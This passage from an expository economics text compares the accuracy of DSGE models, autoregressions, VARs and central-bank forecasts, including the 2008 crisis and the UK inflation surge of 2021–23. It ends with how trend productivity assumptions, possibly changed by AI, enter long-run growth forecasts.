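This explains the low $R^2$ values well. If a variable follows an autoregression with coefficient $\theta$, even the true model has an $R^2$ of only $\theta^{2h}$ when it forecasts $h$ quarters ahead. With the coefficient of 0.3 from the first section, the $R^2$ is 9% one quarter ahead, 0.8% two quarters ahead and practically zero after a year.

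It explains the slopes less well. Forecasts from the true model would rarely move far from the average, but when they did, outcomes would on average move by the same amount. The DSGE model's slope for next quarter's inflation was about six standard errors below one. Del Negro and Schorfheide accept that the low $R^2$ values fit the low persistence of growth and inflation in those years, but take the slopes and intercepts as evidence that the forecasts were deficient. David Romer noted in the discussion of the paper that the model had predicted noticeable variation in inflation. A model in which good policy makes inflation unpredictable should have produced almost flat forecasts.

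The case against the model is weaker for output growth because the slopes are estimated imprecisely. Sims thought the DSGE model's growth forecasts for two or more quarters ahead would probably pass a formal test, while the staff's and the Bayesian VAR's forecasts clearly would not.

A forecaster with the correct model would also have to estimate its parameters, and estimation errors add noise to the forecasts and lower the slope. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) reports an extreme case, in which a DSGE model fitted to its own simulated data could not forecast, even with centuries of data. That supports Edge and Gürkaynak's view that poor forecasts don't prove a DSGE model wrong. But if even a correct model can fail to forecast, economists need some reason other than forecast accuracy to trust one DSGE model over another.

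Edward Herbst and Schorfheide used a more direct check in 2011, which Del Negro and Schorfheide describe in their review. They simulated an estimated DSGE model many times, made forecasts from the simulated data, and recorded how large the errors would be if the model were true. The Smets-Wouters model's actual errors for inflation and the interest rate were within the range this implied, so their size gives no reason to reject the model's account of inflation. Its actual errors for output growth were smaller than the simulations implied, which suggests that the model overstates how volatile output is, possibly because its estimated shocks are too persistent.

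### Stronger statistical competitors

Sims also complained that the Bayesian VAR used a default prior that nobody had checked against the data. A better prior might have made the VAR harder to beat. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, kept that VAR but added simpler competitors: an autoregression, a three-variable VAR, a no-change forecast, and an equally weighted average of seven small equations. They forecast US data for 1992–2007, estimating the models for each forecast on the latest 20 years of real-time data. They also handled population data better, since its sudden jumps had probably harmed the model forecasts in the 2010 paper.

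The table shows each competitor's RMSE divided by that of the Smets-Wouters model. Values below one mean that the competitor was more accurate.

| | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth: autoregression | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Output growth: average of seven equations | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Output growth: three-variable VAR | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.59 |
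| Output growth: Bayesian VAR | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Output growth: no change | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Inflation: autoregression | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Inflation: average of seven equations | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Inflation: three-variable VAR | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Inflation: Bayesian VAR | 2.66 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| Inflation: no change | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

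The autoregression forecast output growth better at one quarter, and the DSGE model forecast it better at most longer horizons. The reverse was true for inflation. Gürkaynak and colleagues concluded that no single method is best. However, the differences between the two models were never statistically significant for output growth, while the autoregression's lead for inflation was significant at most horizons from three quarters on.

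The Bayesian VAR was a poor benchmark because its prior pulled growth and inflation towards their latest values. The table shows how badly a no-change forecast does for output growth. DSGE models that were praised in earlier papers for beating this kind of VAR had therefore passed an easy test.

The rankings also changed over time. In the 1990s the autoregression forecast short-run output growth better than the DSGE model, but by the mid-2000s it had lost this advantage. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to those of the simple models towards the end of the period. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest that this may be because the end of the period was the model's first real test, since Smets and Wouters had chosen its features to fit data up to about 2004. Ricardo Reis had similarly argued that using real-time data in the 2010 paper kept later information out of the estimated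 parameters but not out of the equations, which economists had adjusted for years to fit the same history.

The result for inflation depends on how much history is used to estimate the models. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used all the data available at each date instead of the latest 20 years, the autoregression's errors for inflation were 9 to 55% larger than the DSGE model's across all horizons. They call the two sets of results qualitatively similar, but with the 20-year window the autoregression forecast inflation more accurately than the DSGE model beyond one quarter.

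The likely reason is the high inflation of the 1970s. A longer sample includes those years, which raises the average to which an autoregression's forecasts return. The DSGE model was less affected because Smets and Wouters gave it a tight prior centred on average inflation of about 2.5% a year. When Del Negro and Schorfheide loosened this prior, the estimate of average inflation rose from just under 3% to between 4 and 5%, and the model's forecasts got worse. They point out that the tight prior partly reflects hindsight. When they instead added professional forecasters' surveyed expectations for inflation over the next ten years, a version with the loose prior forecast slightly better than the original. Much of the difference in accuracy between the theoretical and statistical models therefore depended on the long-run average each assumed, and the survey was the best source for that average.

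### What does the theory contribute?

Del Negro and Schorfheide see value in DSGE forecasts even if other models are more accurate. Their review compared twelve sets of DSGE results from nine studies with autoregressions that used two lags and were estimated on the same kind of data. One quarter ahead, the DSGE models were about as accurate as the autoregressions for output growth and mostly less accurate for inflation and interest rates. One year ahead, more than half of them beat the autoregressions for output growth, and about half did for inflation and interest rates. They concluded that carefully specified DSGE models can compete with simple benchmarks, mainly at medium horizons, but that a statistical model designed for one particular series can beat them.

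They argue that DSGE models are worth using because one model can forecast several variables together, explain the forecast and show what a different policy would do. They compare it to a decathlete, who needn't be the fastest runner. Gürkaynak and colleagues took them to be proposing the DSGE model as the standard benchmark for other forecasts, and rejected this because the most accurate model kept changing. The two positions are compatible on the evidence, since a central bank may accept slightly larger errors in return for an explanation, though someone who only wants the forecast itself has less reason to.

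Wickens, in *How Useful Are DSGE Macroeconomic Models for Forecasting?*, offers an explanation for the frequent ties. A DSGE model's forecast has a backward-looking part, which works much like a time-series model, and a forward-looking part, which depends on the expected future values of outside influences such as productivity. These influences are hard to predict, so the forward-looking part adds little accuracy. On this account, better theory improves forecasts only if the forecaster can also predict these influences.

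Two equally accurate forecasts can contain different information, and combining them is useful when they do. Fair (2018), in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, tested for this by regressing outcomes on both a DSGE forecast and a forecast based only on past values in one regression. If both coefficients are clearly non-zero, each forecast contains information the other lacks. For real GDP, the DSGE forecasts contained information that the forecasts based on past values lacked, but the latter added nothing to the DSGE forecasts. This is good evidence that theory can contribute to GDP forecasts, but it gives no reason to combine DSGE forecasts with that particular statistical forecast.

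### Combined forecasts at two central banks

Adolfson, Andersson and colleagues (2007), in *Modern Forecasting Models in Action*, tested a combination of official and model forecasts at the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. They compared the bank's published forecasts for 1999–2005, which included a lot of judgement, with those from a 15-variable DSGE model and a seven-variable Bayesian VAR. All three beat a naive forecast of unchanged annual inflation. The VAR forecast inflation very well up to six quarters ahead, and the DSGE model was best beyond that. The DSGE model forecast interest rates less accurately than a no-change forecast did, mostly because it overpredicted growth and inflation.

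Adolfson and colleagues combined the forecasts by weighting them according to the size of their past errors and how closely those errors moved together, using only errors known at each date. At every horizon, the combined forecast did very well for inflation and was close to the best for interest rates, where market rates were slightly more accurate at short horizons and the VAR at longer ones. So a forecaster who didn't know in advance which method would be best lost little accuracy by combining them.

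Two episodes suggest why judgement and models complemented each other. In 2001, animal diseases pushed up food prices. The bank's specialists recognised a one-off rise in the price level, but the DSGE model treated it like any other inflation shock, so its inflation forecasts for the next two years were too high. In early 2003, after a cold, dry winter had raised electricity prices, the specialists correctly predicted that inflation would drop as those prices fell back. They underestimated how long inflation would stay low, while the DSGE model predicted this correctly once the decline had begun.

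The evidence covers only seven years of fairly stable inflation under a fixed target, conditions that Adolfson and colleagues thought favoured the DSGE model. They also didn't try the combination for GDP, because the models used revised GDP figures that the bank's forecasters hadn't had, which made a fair comparison impossible.

More recent evidence from the Bank of England does include GDP. The Bank's published forecast is a hybrid in the broad sense, since staff combine statistical models, COMPASS and judgement. The table shows the RMSE of other forecasts for 2015–25 divided by the RMSE of the published forecast, so values above one mean the Bank's forecast was more accurate.

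| | GDP growth, 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | Inflation, 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS alone | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outside forecasters | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One year ahead, the Bank's combination was clearly more accurate for growth than an autoregression and slightly more accurate than a Bayesian VAR. Its advantage was far larger for the current quarter, where the three models' errors for growth were about three times the Bank's. The Bank credits this to staff judgement during the pandemic. At two and three years ahead, the methods were almost equally accurate. COMPASS did worse than the VAR for growth a year ahead but better for inflation, so here too neither the theory-based model nor the statistical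 one was better overall.

Beyond the current quarter, COMPASS and the VAR used the Bank staff's short-term forecasts and the same assumptions about matters such as energy prices, while the autoregression used only past values. The forecasts from the two larger models were therefore already partly combined. The retrospective COMPASS forecasts also benefit from hindsight about inflation, because they come from the 2025 version of the model, and staff had improved its energy sector after the 2022 price shock.

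The pandemic also dominates the figures for growth. The Bank's RMSE one year ahead was 5.1 points for the whole period, but 0.5 for 2015–19 and 1.5 for 2022–25. The ratio of 1.3 therefore mostly reflects how badly an autoregression forecast the collapse and rebound in output, and is a poor guide to how much combining models improves forecasts in an ordinary year.

The autoregression forecast the labour market at least as well as the Bank at some horizons. Its wage growth forecasts were about as accurate as the Bank's at every horizon. Its errors for unemployment were 20% smaller than the Bank's at one year, but 20 to 30% larger at two and three years. The Bank attributes part of its short-term unemployment errors to the government's pandemic job-support scheme. Its forecasts assumed the scheme would end on the announced date, which the government kept changing. An autoregression makes no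 assumption about government policy, so its forecasts did not have this source of error.

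## How did these models do when the economy changed abruptly?

Averages over a decade don't show how forecasts perform in a crisis. Forecasts tend to do worst when the crisis brings a structural break, a lasting change in the relations or trends that generated past data. In the autoregression from the first section, for example, growth returns to an average of 2%. If the true average falls to 1%, then after a quarter of 1% growth the equation still predicts 1.7% for the next quarter and about 2% for a year later. The forecasts will stay too high until someone changes the equation.

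Castle, Clements and Hendry argue that breaks of this kind are the main cause of forecast failure, including in the Great Recession of 2008–09, and that a badly specified model does fairly little harm without them. A model that gets the causes wrong can still get the averages right as long as they don't change. A structural model may do better after a break, because the forecaster can adjust the part of the model that represents what changed and keep the rest. But the model must already include that part, and the forecaster has to notice the change and judge its size.

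### US monetary policy after 1979

Many economists believe that the Federal Reserve responded more strongly to inflation under Paul Volcker, who became its chair in 1979, and his successor Alan Greenspan than it had before. Del Negro and Schorfheide tried to predict the effects of this change with their three-variable DSGE-VAR, whose theory already included the central bank's rule for setting interest rates. They compared a long-run response to inflation of 1.1, roughly the old policy, with 1.8, roughly the new one. For each extra point of inflation, the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) eventually rises by only 0.1 points under the first and by 0.8 points under the second.

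Del Negro and Schorfheide estimated the model on data from before the change, replaced only the policy parameter, and simulated 80 quarters many times under each policy. With the parameter at 1.8, the predictions for the variability of inflation clustered around the actual figure for the years after the third quarter of 1982, while at 1.1 they tended to be too high. The predictions for the interest rate were less clearly successful, with too little variability at 1.8 and usually too much at 1.1. Changing the policy hardly affected the predicted variability of output growth, so the model missed the fall in that variability after 1979. They suggest that this fall may have come from a change in productivity shocks and not from monetary policy. The model takes the size of those shocks as given, so it could not predict such a change.

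Any finite weight on the theory also keeps data from the old regime in the forecast. The artificial observations reflect the new policy, but the actual ones all predate it. Suppose the theory implies that 0.8 of any departure of inflation from its average survives into the next quarter under the old policy and 0.4 under the new one, while the estimate from the old data is 0.9. With λ at 0.6 and equal second moments, the combined estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.71, a drop of 0.15 compared with the theory's 0.4. With λ at 5, it would fall by 0.33. If inflation also varies less in the theory under the new policy, the artificial observations affect the estimate even less.

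Del Negro and Schorfheide keep the old data to correct errors in the theory. This assumes that the theory makes the same errors under the old and new policies, which data from the old regime can't confirm. The usual way of choosing λ can't test this assumption either, because it measures how well the theory fits the period before the change. Only an infinite λ fully meets Lucas's critique, but then the old data no longer correct the theory's errors.

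The experiment was also easier than the task a forecaster faced in 1979. Del Negro and Schorfheide acknowledge that it was not a pure out-of-sample test, because the value of 1.8 came from studies of the Volcker and Greenspan years. In 1979 a forecaster would have had to guess how strongly Volcker would respond to inflation and whether the change would last. Del Negro and Schorfheide also left out the transition from high to low inflation between 1979 and 1982. In the model, people understand a new policy at once, whereas actual households and firms may have taken years to believe in it. The test therefore covers the calmer period that followed and provides little evidence about the abrupt change itself.

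### The 2008 crash with and without credit spreads

Del Negro and Schorfheide examined how much financial frictions would have changed DSGE forecasts of the 2008 crisis. As in the dynamic pool, they compared a Smets-Wouters model with a version that adds frictions and data on credit spreads (corporate minus government bond yields). For three dates in the crisis, they produced forecasts from each model using the data available at the time and compared them with the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters.

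In October 2007, the Blue Chip forecasters expected growth at an annual rate of 2% or more. The DSGE models predicted weaker growth, and the version with frictions put the probability of falling output at 50% or higher in each quarter. But none of the models predicted the collapse in the fourth quarter of 2008, when output fell by about 1.7%, or 6.6% at an annual rate. That drop was outside even the 90% range of the model with frictions.

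By July 2008, the model without frictions and the Blue Chip forecasters both expected weak growth that year and a rebound in 2009. The model with frictions predicted roughly zero growth for the fourth quarter and no strong rebound. It also assigned a much higher probability to a steep fall, so the actual outcome was only just outside its 90% range. This forecast, made two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, is probably the best evidence that including frictions gave some advance warning.

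In January 2009, the fourth quarter was over but the official GDP figure had not come out. The forecasts for that quarter differed widely:

| Forecast made in January 2009 | Output growth in the fourth quarter of 2008, not annualised |
|---|---|
| DSGE model without frictions | 0.5% |
| With frictions, spreads up to the third quarter | 0.0% |
| With frictions, spreads up to the fourth quarter | −1.3% |
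| Blue Chip survey | −1.3% |
| Actual (as published by May 2011) | −1.7% |

Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September, so the average spread for the third quarter barely reflected the panic. Adding financial frictions to the model without newer data lowered the forecast by half a point. Adding the fourth quarter's spread and interest rate lowered it by a further 1.3 points. Most of the reduction therefore depended on current data, and by the time those data were available, the quarter being forecast had already ended. Del Negro and Schorfheide still consider it a significant achievement that the model matched forecasters who had followed the crisis in the news.

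The model without financial frictions forecast better in calm years. A central bank choosing a model in 2006 based on past performance could therefore reasonably have left the frictions out, and it would then have lacked the mechanism when the crisis came.

A model without the right mechanism can still account for a crisis afterwards by attributing it to shocks, but a forecaster can't tell from those shocks when the trouble will end. When Del Negro and Schorfheide fitted the version without frictions to the recession, it attributed the fall in output mainly to two shocks, one to the return that savers and investors require and one to the efficiency of investment. They interpret both as stand-ins for financial trouble. The model also doesn't account for the central bank's inability to cut its rate much below zero. Its interest-rate rule implied a negative rate, so it treated the actual rate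 of about 0.25% as a series of unexpectedly tight policy decisions.

### Forecasting the slow recovery

The tendency of DSGE models to predict a return to trend became a more serious problem after the 2007–09 recession. Shocks in these models usually fade, and output grows faster than normal as it returns to trend. If a shock lowers output by 4% and half of the loss disappears within two years, growth is about one percentage point a year above normal over that period. For this reason, the May 2011 forecast from the version without frictions showed above-trend growth throughout the forecast period. The actual recovery was unusually weak for such a deep recession.

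Frictions can slow a recovery because damaged balance sheets take time to repair, and borrowing stays expensive in the meantime. In January 2009, the version with frictions and current spreads correctly predicted that inflation would remain low for the whole forecast period. The other two DSGE versions mostly overpredicted inflation for 2009 and 2010, and the Blue Chip forecasters expected it to return quickly to about 2%.

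In 2019, Michael Cai, Del Negro and their co-authors published a study of the "lost recovery" after the 2008 crisis, using forecasts that the New York Fed's DSGE model made at the time. The forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters, and clearly better for output growth than the median projections of the Federal Reserve's policymakers. The researchers attributed this largely to the model's financial frictions, which imply a slow recovery after a financial crisis. Some of them were evaluating their own model, but this is still stronger evidence than a reconstruction of 2008, because the New York Fed had added the frictions before the outcomes were known, though too late to forecast the crash.

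### UK inflation in 2021–23

In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return gradually to about 2% by the end of 2023, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The largest error in the quarterly figures was 8.2 percentage points, in the fourth quarter of 2022. The European Central Bank's December 2021 forecast for euro-area inflation was 3.2%, according to Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, but inflation was 9.2% a year later.

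Energy was the largest single cause of the error. The Bank of England had taken its assumed path for gas prices from futures markets, and for the third quarter of 2022 that path was 77% below the actual price. When staff later put actual energy prices into the 2025 version of COMPASS, those prices accounted for about 4 of the 8.2 points. Neither the actual prices nor that version of the model was available when the Bank made its forecast.

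The prices of other countries' exports also rose faster than expected, as demand for goods recovered while supply chains were still disrupted. This unexpected rise explains nearly one more point if import costs feed into British prices as the Bank's models normally assume. Staff attribute about two more points to firms passing on these costs faster and more fully than usual. They made that last estimate by examining the components of inflation afterwards, so forecasters could not have got it from the models. The three figures come from different calculations, so their total, about 7 of the 8.2 points, is only approximate.

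At least half of the peak error therefore came from the inputs. The Bank's models contained a link from energy prices to inflation, but no model of British households and firms could have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The later errors came more clearly from the models themselves. Two-year-ahead forecasts made since August 2021 have been too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Energy prices can't explain these errors, because wholesale prices fell faster after the peak than many of the forecasts had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than expected.

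The Bank thinks second-round effects caused much of the persistence in inflation. Workers who had seen high inflation expected more of it and obtained higher pay, and firms then raised prices to cover their wage costs. After the surge, other economists adapted Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard's model of this process to Britain and estimated that the process added nearly one percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The Bank's main forecasting models also included wages and expectations, but they were linear, so a shock twice as large had twice the effect. They could not represent firms and workers behaving differently once inflation became very high. Policymakers partly compensated with judgement, which reduced forecast errors on average.

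It isn't clear whether this was also a structural break. Workers may have become permanently less willing to accept cuts in real pay, or the effects of one exceptional shock may have taken a long time to fade. The evidence is limited because, by August 2025, the Bank could evaluate only five of the three-year forecasts it had made since the surge began.

All the alternative models in the Bank's comparison, including the statistical ones, made similarly one-sided errors for inflation and wages after 2020. Coroneo likewise found that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the recent misses. A standard autoregression doesn't make up for missing mechanisms, because its forecasts keep returning to inflation's old average.

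### Detecting a new trend from repeated errors

In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the forecast errors, but argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. When errors keep growing in the same direction, they treat this as evidence of a new trend and change the statistical model as soon as they detect it, without needing to explain why inflation surged. They report substantially more accurate forecasts than the Bank's.

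*A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) fits a trend to the logarithm of consumer prices and forecasts one month ahead. After a large miss, the forecaster adds a dummy variable for that month, which absorbs the error and leaves the old trend unchanged. If the cause was a one-off, such as a measurement error, the next forecast should be fine. If the trend has changed, the next forecast will miss in the same direction, usually by more. The forecaster then tests whether a new trend can replace the dummies and, if it can, forecasts with that trend until another large miss.

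One form of new trend puts prices above the old trend by

$$\psi \ln(n+1)$$

after $n$ months, so that prices keep rising relative to the old trend but by less each month. In April 2021, UK prices were 0.7% above the forecast. Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives a $\psi$ of 1.0%, and the new trend then puts prices 1.1% above the old one in the second month and 1.8% above it in the fifth. If the forecaster had treated April as a one-off, the forecast for the second month would have returned to the old trend. A permanent step would have kept prices 0.7% above it.

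Castle and colleagues applied the method to a monthly UK price index that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs. They found four breaks between April 2021 and October 2023. The table shows the errors in the forecasts they made after adapting to each break.

| Break detected from | End of forecast period | RMSE, % of the price level |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | September 2021 | 0.15 |
| October 2021 | March 2022 | 0.40 |
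| April 2022 | September 2023 | 0.47 |
| October 2023 | August 2024 (errors from April) | 0.43 |

The third forecast is the most impressive. It covered 16 months, including the peak of inflation and much of the decline, using a trend that Castle and colleagues had selected from two observations and estimated from one. They point out that part of the decline was arithmetic, because annual inflation falls when prices a year earlier were already high, but the forecast still had to get the price level roughly right.

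For comparison, they cite Coroneo's figures for 2019–23, in which the RMSE one quarter ahead was 2.3 points for a no-change forecast and 1.7 for an autoregression. This comparison exaggerates the method's gain, because Coroneo's figures cover the whole period, while those in the table start after the method has adapted to a break and stop before the next one. The table therefore omits the large errors that revealed the breaks. In INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, Castle describes the forecasts as very accurate except immediately after each shift, but that exception matters a good deal when shifts are frequent. The first two new trends lasted only about six months each, so forecasts a year ahead would have failed in both cases, however quickly the forecaster had adapted. The Bank needs forecasts for two and three years ahead.

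The shape of the new trend matters even more at longer horizons. If prices are 1% above the forecast in the first month, a logarithmic trend puts them 1.6% above the old trend in the second month, and a linear one puts them 2% above it. Ordinary monthly noise can easily hide that difference. After a year, however, the gap from the old trend is 3.7% with the logarithmic trend and 12% with the linear one. Castle and colleagues used a linear trend for the second break and logarithmic trends for the first, third and fourth. They also dated the start of the second break to August 2021 after seeing how the errors developed. A forecaster at the time might have made the same choices, but they had a large effect on the result.

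In simulations with 80 past observations, the method detected more than 90% of breaks from a single new observation when the change in the growth rate was at least four times the standard deviation of the noise. When the change was twice the standard deviation, it needed two observations. False alarms were rare because Castle and colleagues used a strict test. But adopting a new linear trend when no break has occurred makes the forecasts somewhat worse, especially when the trend is estimated from one observation. UK consumer prices suit the method because they are monthly and the official inflation figures are not revised. GDP is harder because the figures are usually quarterly and large revisions can look like a change in trend or hide one.

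### Adding mechanisms or adapting faster?

A clear advantage of faster adaptation is that the forecaster doesn't need to identify the cause. In 2021 the same method could have responded to an energy shock, a shortage of goods or a change in wage bargaining. A structural forecaster has to know which of these to model and how strongly it affects the economy. In August and November 2022, the Bank forecast a prolonged fall in output because energy had become so expensive. Output held up better, partly because energy prices fell and the government subsidised bills. Another reason, staff later concluded, was that a given rise in energy prices harms activity less than their models had assumed.

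Causal models can give earlier warning when their inputs are visible. They can translate a rise in the gas price into an inflation forecast straight away, although they can't predict a war. *Bank of England forecast to hold interest rates 'well into 2027'* (Jones, 2026) reported that on 20 March 2026, during a new disruption to energy supplies from the Gulf, the consultancy Oxford Economics was already predicting that UK inflation would exceed 4% in the second half of the year. A forecaster who relied only on errors in past inflation forecasts would have had to wait until higher energy costs appeared in consumer prices.

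A central bank also needs to know what effects its own decisions will have. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023, and most of that increase came after the start of the successful 16-month forecast. In an earlier version of the work, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) asked how policymakers would have interpreted such a forecast. Its accuracy might mean that interest rates have small and slow effects, that the surge was mostly due to global energy prices, or that higher rates turned a linear rise in prices into a logarithmic one, which happened to match the forecast. The trend fits all three explanations equally well, although they have very different implications for policy.

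Critics can fairly charge that economists add mechanisms only after a crisis has shown that they matter. The timing differed in the three episodes. The DSGE model that Del Negro and Schorfheide applied to 1979 included the policy rule, but they built the model two decades later and took the size of the policy change from later studies. The theory of financial frictions was in print by 1999, but most central banks had not adopted it by 2008. In 2021 the Bank's models included energy and wages, but it modelled both too simply. Using real-time data doesn't solve the problem because, as Reis pointed out, hindsight can still enter through the equations.

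The same objection applies to the trend method. Castle and colleagues developed it with the inflation surge in mind and tested it on that surge. Only the forecasts for April to August 2024 used data released after they had finished the original analysis. Those forecasts were generally a little low but still fairly accurate. The New York Fed's forecasts of the recovery show that adding a mechanism after one event can help forecast the next, at least when the first event causes the second. Five months of UK inflation and one US recovery are not enough to say which remedy works better in general.

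Forecasters can use both. Castle and colleagues propose their method as an addition to the Bank's suite of models, and the Bank's technical paper *Learning from forecast errors* (2026) includes methods for detecting weaknesses in its forecasts in real time. Staff can tell from repeated errors that the old trend no longer holds, often before they know why. They still need an explanation to judge whether the new trend will last six months or several years. In April 2022, for example, that judgement depended largely on what would happen to the price of gas.

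## How do official forecasts treat long-run growth, and where does AI enter?

A forecast of output twenty years ahead depends almost entirely on the assumed trend in productivity. Overestimating next year's growth by one percentage point makes the level of output 1% too high, while overestimating trend growth by half a point makes it about 10% too high after twenty years. If AI changes long-run growth, it will mainly be by changing this trend. Most forecasting models, including those that derive everything else from theory, take the trend from past data.

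### The technology trend in DSGE models

A typical DSGE forecasting model describes technology with two lines:

$$\ln A_t = \ln A_{t-1} + \gamma + z_t, \qquad z_t = \rho\,z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

$A_t$ is total factor productivity (TFP), $\gamma$ is its average growth per quarter, and $z_t$ is a persistent shock driven by random surprises $\varepsilon_t$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5%, or about 2% a year, and $\rho$ is 0.3. A surprise of 1% raises growth by 1 point this quarter, 0.3 points in the next and 0.09 in the one after. TFP ends up permanently 1.4% higher than it would otherwise have been, but growth returns to 0.5% a quarter within about a year.

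As in the three-equation model from the first section, nothing in the model determines $\gamma$. The modeller estimates it from past growth, usually with a prior, so a twenty-year growth forecast from such a model extrapolates from past growth. Smets and Wouters's 2007 model lets technology fluctuate around a fixed trend, and they estimated US trend growth at about 0.43% a quarter, or 1.7% a year.

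The theory does help predict the effects of a change in trend growth. People who expect their incomes to grow faster want to spend some of the increase early, so the real interest rate has to rise until they are willing to wait. Under the most common assumption about preferences, an extra percentage point of trend growth raises the long-run real interest rate by one percentage point. A central bank could use this to work out how faster growth from AI would affect interest rates, but it would first have to assume a growth rate.

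The technology equation also implies that very fast long-run growth is practically impossible. Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the shocks don't persist, and the forecaster has estimated $\gamma$ from fifty years of data. Good and bad quarters largely cancel out over twenty years, so the standard deviation of average annual growth over that period is only about 0.4 points, including the uncertainty about $\gamma$. If the central forecast is 2%, average growth of 5% would be about seven standard deviations above it. The model gives that outcome a negligible probability because it assumes that $\gamma$ never changes, not because of any evidence about AI.

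### Anchoring the long run of a VAR

A VAR also needs a long-run growth rate, and small estimation errors can make that rate implausible. With one variable and the equation $g_t = c + a\,g_{t-1} + e_t$, forecasts settle at $c/(1-a)$. If $a$ is 0.9, raising $c$ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises long-run growth from 2% to 3%. An economist may have a good idea of the long-run average but no opinion about $c$.

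Mattias Villani dealt with this in *Steady-State Priors for Vector Autoregressions* (2009) by rewriting the equation as

$$g_t - \mu = a\,(g_{t-1} - \mu) + e_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, or steady state. The forecaster can now put a prior directly on $\mu$. Villani reported substantial gains in forecast accuracy on Swedish data. He was also one of the economists who tested the Riksbank's forecasts for 1999–2005, and the VAR that did so well for inflation in that test had a prior of this kind.

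Inflation suits the method because the central bank announces a target and acts to meet it. Nobody sets a target for productivity growth, so the forecaster has to get $\mu$ from a historical average, a survey or a theory, and correcting a bad choice will take many years of data. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, its average over ten years has a standard error of 0.38. By the shrinkage formula from the first section, a prior on $\mu$ with a standard deviation of 0.25 would still have 70% of the weight after those ten years.

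In *Priors for the Long Run* (2019), Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri start instead from a common prediction of economic theory, that output, consumption and investment grow together, so the ratios between them are fairly stable. A VAR without such guidance tends to attribute slow movements in past data to a predictable return from an unusual starting point, and it then projects similar movements far into the future.

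Their method combines the levels of the variables. For consumption and output, one combination is the gap between their logarithms, which should return to normal according to theory. Another is the sum of the logarithms, which represents the shared trend and has no normal level. Under the prior, neither combination helps to predict future changes, but the prior is looser for the gap, so the data can more easily show that consumption falls back after running ahead of output. The error-correction equations in semi-structural models build in that return from the start, whereas this method treats it only as a tendency that the data can confirm or reject. The data also help to set how tight each part of the prior is.

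Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri tested this on US data with VARs of three, five and seven variables, forecasting up to ten years ahead. Their prior improved considerably on the Minnesota prior and on an older prior for persistent series, mainly at long horizons. The outcomes ran from 1985 to 2013, which is fewer than three non-overlapping ten-year periods, so there is very little independent evidence for the ten-year results.

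The prior also contains no information about how fast the shared trend rises. It keeps consumption from drifting away from output over ten years, but the growth rate of both still comes from past data. AI could even make the long-run relationships that theory supplies less reliable. For example, theory usually implies that real wages keep pace with output per hour. If AI reduces workers' share of income, wages will fall behind, and a model with a tight prior on the ratio of wages to output per hour will keep predicting that they catch up.

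### Models with research and adoption

Some DSGE models do explain productivity. In *Medium-Term Business Cycles* (2006), Diego Comin and Mark Gertler built one in which firms pay for research that creates new technologies and then pay again to put them to use. Leaving out obsolescence, the core of such a model is

$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t + N_t, \qquad U_{t+1} = U_t + \lambda_t\,(Z_t - U_t).$$

$Z_t$ is the number of technologies that exist, $U_t$ is the number in use, $N_t$ is the number of new discoveries, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the backlog that firms adopt each quarter. Productivity rises with $U_t$. Both $N_t$ and $\lambda_t$ depend on how much firms spend, which depends on the profits they expect.

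Suppose firms use 100 of 110 known technologies and adopt 5% of the unused ones each quarter, or half a technology. Discoveries also add half a technology a quarter, so the backlog stays at 10. If productivity is proportional to the number of technologies in use, it grows by 0.5% a quarter. If a recession then cuts the adoption rate to 3%, after two years the backlog is 11.4 and productivity is 1.4% lower than it would have been. The loss shrinks only as firms work through the backlog, which can take years after demand has recovered. In an ordinary DSGE model, a fall in demand has no such effect on TFP.

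Comin and Gertler showed that a model like this can turn short disturbances into swings in productivity that last for decades. In 2019, Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and Martinez estimated a related model on US data and concluded that the 2007–09 recession itself caused a significant part of the weakness in productivity that followed, because it slowed firms' adoption of new technology. A forecaster using the usual technology equation would have had to treat that weakness as a series of negative shocks unrelated to the recession.

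Neither study tested the model as a forecasting tool. Comin and Gertler compared simulated fluctuations with actual ones, and Anzoategui and colleagues explained a slowdown that had already happened. As with financial frictions in 2008, a mechanism that explains an episode well afterwards may or may not have helped forecast it. A proper test would take a long time because the effects build up over many years.

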